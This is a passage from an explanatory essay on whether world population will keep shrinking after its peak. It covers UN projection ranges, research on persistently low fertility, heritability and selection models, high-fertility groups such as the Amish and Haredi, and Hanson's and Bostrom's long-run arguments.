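A more serious gap is in how the projections treat errors that countries share. If each country's fertility differed from its projection independently, the errors would largely cancel out and the world total would be quite certain. The UN's statisticians allow for some links between countries that share a border, a region or a former colonial ruler, but not for a new cause that lowers births nearly everywhere at once, which is what Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think is happening. The low scenario, with half a child fewer per woman in every country,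 ends at about 7 billion people in 2100, about 2 billion below the bottom of the 95% range. All 2,000 paths also come from a single model, which the statisticians fitted to the years since 1950, a period in which almost no country kept its fertility below 1 for long.

The ranges also give almost no information about the chance of a die-off, because the UN generally assumes that life expectancy will keep rising, from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. The projected peak in the 2080s depends on that assumption, so it isn't evidence that death rates will stay low.

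Leaving disasters out of population projections has made little difference so far. The UN counts about 66 million extra deaths from wars, famines, natural disasters and Covid-19 between 1950 and 2023, roughly as many as now die of all causes in a single year. Its figure for famines, about 21 million, is lower than most estimates for China's famine alone, but adding another 20 million would hardly change the comparison. The collapse that Rees expects would kill billions of people this century, far more than any disaster in the UN's record since 1950.

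## Whether low birth rates will last

After world population peaks, it will shrink for as long as women have too few children to replace their own generation. If birth rates recover, the population could level off or grow again, and renewed growth would eventually run into the limits that worried Malthus.

### Countries where fertility fell low

In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, looked for countries that had recovered from low fertility and found none. In 24 countries with good records, cohort fertility has at some point fallen below 1.9 children per woman. No later generation of women in any of these countries has averaged 2.1, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026).

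Geruso and Spears used cohort fertility because the yearly rate can jump without women having more children over their lives. In 1966 Romania's government banned most abortions and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. The yearly rate rose from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7 in 1967, then fell back as women found other ways to avoid having children. Geruso and Spears report that the policy did not change lifetime family size.

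Encouraging childless women to become mothers would not be enough for birth rates to recover in most places. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, compared women born twenty years apart in 19 countries. Cohort fertility fell by 0.25 children on average, with 38% of the fall explained by greater childlessness and the rest by mothers having fewer children. In 12 of 31 countries, even the women who had children averaged fewer than 2.1 children. In Japan, however, childlessness rose from 15% to 27% and explains about two thirds of the fall.

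This is good evidence about the next few decades and much weaker evidence about the next few centuries. The youngest women in the data were born in 1979, so the record covers little more than one generation of low fertility in any country. The countries also influenced each other, so they are not 24 independent cases. The choice of cut-off matters too, because American women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average and those born in 1978 had 2.20, which would count as a recovery if the cut-off were 2.0. That recovery probably won't last, as the annual American fertility rate has since dropped to about 1.6 children per woman.

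The one large recovery in birth rates on record is the baby boom around and after the Second World War. In England and Wales, women born around 1907 had about 1.8 children each, and those born in the mid-1930s had about 2.4. Few demographers predicted it. In 1935 Enid Charles calculated that if birth and death rates kept falling as they recently had, England and Wales would have fewer than 5 million people by 2035. They now have more than 60 million. Researchers still disagree about what caused the boom, which makes it hard to say how likely another one is.

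Geruso and Spears (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that nothing pushes fertility to settle near two children per woman, although some people expect it to do so by itself. Nobody sets a country's average, which results from couples' separate decisions. Fertility has fallen further in many countries where it was already below replacement a decade ago, according to *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026). Geruso and Spears cite a projection by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

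### Why growth might return

Fertility could also recover without anyone changing how many children they want. People from large families tend to have more children than people from small ones. If they pass that tendency on, their descendants will make up a growing share of the population, and average fertility will rise.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled whether low fertility can last in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. People in their model inherit preferences from their parents and can copy lifestyles from others. When a small-family lifestyle appears, everyone inclined to like it adopts it, and fertility drops. Those who still prefer large families then have most of the children, and fertility rises again. Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that low fertility lasts only if new small-family lifestyles keep appearing.

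*What if fertility decline isn't permanent?* (Burger and DeLong, 2016) gives two other ways that fertility could rise. A large and unequal population may not keep the same small-family norm everywhere. Modern life also needs ever more resources, and if people could no longer sustain it, the conditions that lowered birth rates might presumably weaken.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put numbers on the effect of selection. They took the UN's projection method and replaced its long-run fertility level with a formula that animal breeders use:

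change in fertility every five years = (h² ÷ 6) × (θ − f)

Here f is fertility and h² is the share of variation in family size due to genes, which they set at 0.3 based on twin and family studies. The 6 is the number of five-year periods in a generation. θ is the average number of children in the family a child comes from, which is always larger than f when family sizes differ. If three women have 0, 2 and 4 children, the average is 2 children per woman. But four of the six children come from the family with four children, so the average child comes from a family with 3.3 children.

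With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assumed, θ equals f + 1. In their model, fertility therefore rises by 0.05 children per woman every five years, or 0.3 per generation, in every country that has completed its demographic transition, however low its fertility starts. They project that by the end of the century Europe will have 2.46 children per woman and the world will have 12.4 billion people, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN's assumptions at the time.

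The forecast was that European fertility would rise by about 0.1 children per woman in the decade after 2015, but it fell by about 0.2, to 1.4. Collins and Page had warned that their model assumes no new lifestyles or other shocks that would lower births. One decade does not refute selection, which works slowly, but it suggests that cultural change can easily outweigh selection for a generation or more.

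It is also unclear how strongly family size passes from parents to children. The statistician Ronald Fisher estimated in 1930 that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had. Kolk and colleagues report that such links have been growing stronger. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for the generation of the late 1920s. The economist Tom Vogl found in 2020 that in countries with fertility below three children per woman, differences between families raise average fertility by about 4%. In a country averaging 1.6 children per woman, that is less than a tenth of a child.

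### When a minority can become the majority

Selection works much faster if a distinct group keeps both its large families and its children. The group grows only if

children per woman × share of children who stay > 2.1

Suppose such a group makes up 1% of a population of 100 million. Its women have 6 children each, and 85% of the children stay. The group then multiplies by 2.4 every generation. The other 99 million, with a fertility rate of about 1.5, shrink by 30% a generation and absorb the people who leave the group.

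| Generation | Group (millions) | Everyone else (millions) | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 69.7 | 3% |
| 2 | 5.9 | 49.8 | 11% |
| 3 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 28% |
| 4 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 52% |

The total falls to about 52 million in the third generation and is back above 100 million by the fifth. In that case, a decline caused by low fertility would last about a century before growth returned.

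The result is very sensitive to what the group does. This table shows the same population after four generations under other assumptions.

| Children per woman in the group | Share who stay | Total (millions) | Group's share | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 67 | 52% | Growth |
| 6 | 50% | 36 | 12% | Growth, more slowly |
| 6, falling by one each generation to 2 | 85% | 37 | 26% | Decline |
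| 3 | 65% | 26 | 3% | Decline |

*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, by Arenberg, Geruso, Spears and others (2022), shows that a population can keep shrinking even when daughters tend to have families similar in size to their mothers'. In its example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, but only 80% of those daughters also have high fertility, which leaves 0.96 per mother. A quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women switch to the high-fertility group, but the whole population still shrinks. A correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes therefore cannot prove that growth will return. However, the population in the example shrinks by only about 1.3% a generation, even though its low-fertility women have fewer than 0.7 children each.

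Their evidence on falling fertility is stronger than the example. In 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries, where about 60% of the world's babies are born, they found that the number of children women had by age 30 was declining in all but two. In India, this number was declining in all 16 groups they compared, which were divided by region, religion, schooling and whether the women lived in a town. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but lifetime fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

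Most large high-fertility populations are therefore moving towards small families. For selection to raise birth rates, a group would have to keep having large families for a century or more, and so far only a few small groups have.

### The Amish and Haredi Jews

The Amish, a Christian group of German and Swiss origin who limit their use of modern technology, come closest to the worked example. According to Penn State, Amish women have 6.1 children on average and about 85% of people born Amish stay Amish. Only 154 outsiders have joined in the past 70 or 80 years, so nearly all the growth comes from births. *Amish fertility in the United States*, by Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, checks the fertility figure against census survey data and reports just over six children per woman from both sources. They identified likely Amish respondents in the survey by Pennsylvania Dutch language, farming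 and the lack of a telephone.

There were several thousand Amish in 1910 and 421,200 in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. The population grew by 32% in nine years, which is a doubling time of about 22 years. It grew by about 2.5% in the latest year, which would double it in 28 years, though a single year's estimate is rough. At these rates, the Amish would need roughly 215 to 270 years to match the present US population.

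That assumes their way of life would survive an 800-fold increase. Geruso and Spears doubt that the social pressure that holds a small community together would work among hundreds of millions of people. The Amish also want to live in the countryside, and they rely on other Americans for hospitals, manufactured goods and customers. In *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, Shetler and Anderson found that Amish birth rates within a single Ohio county already vary with the attitudes of the people living nearby.

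Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews are a larger group than the Amish and live mostly in cities, so a shortage of farmland would not stop their growth. They make up about one in seven Israelis. Haredi women in Israel had about 7.5 children each in the early 2000s and about 6.4 two decades later. Much of the drop followed cuts in child allowances in 2003, which suggests that even very religious families respond to money. Times and Seasons' *Amish and Haredi Family Sizes* (2025) identified both groups in US government data by the languages they speak at home and found very large families. Its trend over time is less reliable, because less religious families have been giving up Yiddish, so the remaining speakers are the ones with the most children.

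The Amish and Haredi together number about 2.5 million, or 0.03% of the world's people. If neither group changed, and everyone else shrank as in the example, the two groups would outnumber the rest of the world in about seven generations. Geruso and Spears cite a simulation by another researcher in which a small high-fertility group needed about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

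The Hutterites, whose birth rates the Princeton project used as its yardstick, are a reason to doubt that high-fertility groups will keep having large families. Hutterite women had about ten children each in the early twentieth century but about five by around 1990, although most still lived in religious colonies. A group can apparently keep its faith and most of its members while its families shrink. However, one group that kept its birth rate high for several centuries would be enough for growth to return, and nobody can rule that out.

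### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Geruso and Spears think the greater danger is that decline will continue. If world fertility settled at 1.66, the American level in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall below 20 million by 2345 and below 10 million by 2445, a level they note was last seen in about 800 BCE. That comparison overstates the decline, because people then died young. If people live to 80, 10 million births a year still means roughly a billion people, about as many as in 1800.

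According to *Making the Case for People* (Oppenheimer, 2025), their book *After the Spike* (2025) argues that humanity's problem will be too few people. A larger population can specialise more and has more people to share fixed costs, such as the cost of developing a vaccine. Above all, it has more people to come up with new ideas.

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of history on this in 1993. Discovering an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so technology should improve faster in a larger population. While most people lived near subsistence, better technology fed more people. Together, these two effects make the growth rate rise with population, as in von Foerster's doomsday equation. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other after the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the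 Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. But the regions differed in many other ways, including which plants and animals people could domesticate, and a handful of cases is weak evidence.

In 2022 Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out what happens in such models if population shrinks for ever. Suppose knowledge now grows by g a year and the number of people, including researchers, falls by η a year. Then

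final knowledge ÷ present knowledge = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. An estimate for the American economy puts it at about 3. If β is close to zero, the formula becomes e^(g/η). The table assumes that knowledge now grows by 1% a year.

| Long-run fertility | Yearly population decline | Final knowledge if ideas get no harder to find | Final knowledge if β is 3 |
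|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 times |
| 1.4 | 1.3% | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.0 | 2.4% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

Knowledge never declines in this model, so people do not become poorer, but living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero. If the population grows instead, living standards keep rising without end.

The formula assumes that the share of people who do research stays the same, but it could rise substantially. South Korea has over nine researchers for every thousand people, while the world had a little over one in 2018. A world of one billion people with South Korea's share would have about as many researchers as there were in 2018. By Geruso and Spears's figures, such a rise could postpone the problem to around the middle of the twenty-fifth century. If machines did much of the research, new ideas would depend even less on population.

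The demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz agree that fertility will not rebound as countries develop, but do not see this as a threat. In a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they reject replacement fertility as a goal and argue that lasting low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, according to IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?* Lutz has long argued that smaller generations can be better educated, and that better-educated people are more productive and healthier into old age. The economist Adair Turner makes a similar case, according to Nater (2026) in *Experts*, written for Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich co-founded in 1968 as Zero Population Growth.

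This reply is convincing for the next few generations. Hundreds of millions of children in Africa and South Asia still get little schooling, so the number of well-educated adults can grow for decades while births fall. It is less convincing for later centuries, because schooling cannot keep increasing forever and a fertility rate of 1.4 makes each generation a third smaller than the last. Economics Observatory also points out that many countries now reach low fertility at lower incomes than the rich countries did, so they will have less money for schools and pensions as they age. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2025), in *The Debate over Falling Fertility*, call the overall effect on humanity's future ambiguous.

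### The very long run

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks neither stagnation nor comfortable decline can last, because selection will eventually win. His argument in Overcoming Bias' *Future Fertility* runs roughly like this:

1. People differ in how many children they want, and they pass some of the difference on through genes or culture.
2. As long as enough people are free to choose, a substantial part of the population will in time consist of people inclined to double their numbers at least every century.
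3. The economy cannot keep doubling every century for ever.
4. Income per person therefore falls until people can no longer afford more children.

The third step is hard to dispute. A population that doubles every century grows about 1,000-fold in a thousand years and about 10³⁰-fold in ten thousand. The second step is weaker, because it requires a trait for large families to survive every cultural change over a very long time. Hanson's examples were the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons. Hutterite families had already shrunk by half, and the fertility rate in largely Mormon Utah has fallen from about 2.6 in 2008 to about 1.8.

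Hanson has since come to doubt that selection will reverse the decline soon, and in a later post he asked why it had not done so in ancient Greece and Rome. One of the two researchers behind the heritability forecast replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that anyone who expects a long decline has to explain how culture could keep cancelling an effect that builds up with every generation. Another reader doubted that low fertility had ever shrunk Rome's population as a whole. Hanson's time scale for selection is a thousand to a million years, so his argument allows for a decline of several centuries.

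The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014). He saw the present, in which income has grown faster than population, as an exception to the normal condition of living things, and thought high-fertility groups could end this exception.

Both add that future people might be computer programs. Software takes minutes to copy, so a population of digital minds could double as fast as anyone could build computers to run it. Competition between copies would push their wages down to the cost of electricity and hardware, and subsistence living might return within years instead of millennia.

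Governments could prevent a return to subsistence by limiting births, but Hanson thinks that would take strong central coordination, since any country that allowed large families would grow at the expense of the others. A return to subsistence might not involve a die-off either. Population could slowly approach the most people that resources can support, with poverty holding down births and shortening lives, as Malthus described. It could crash only if it first overshot that limit.
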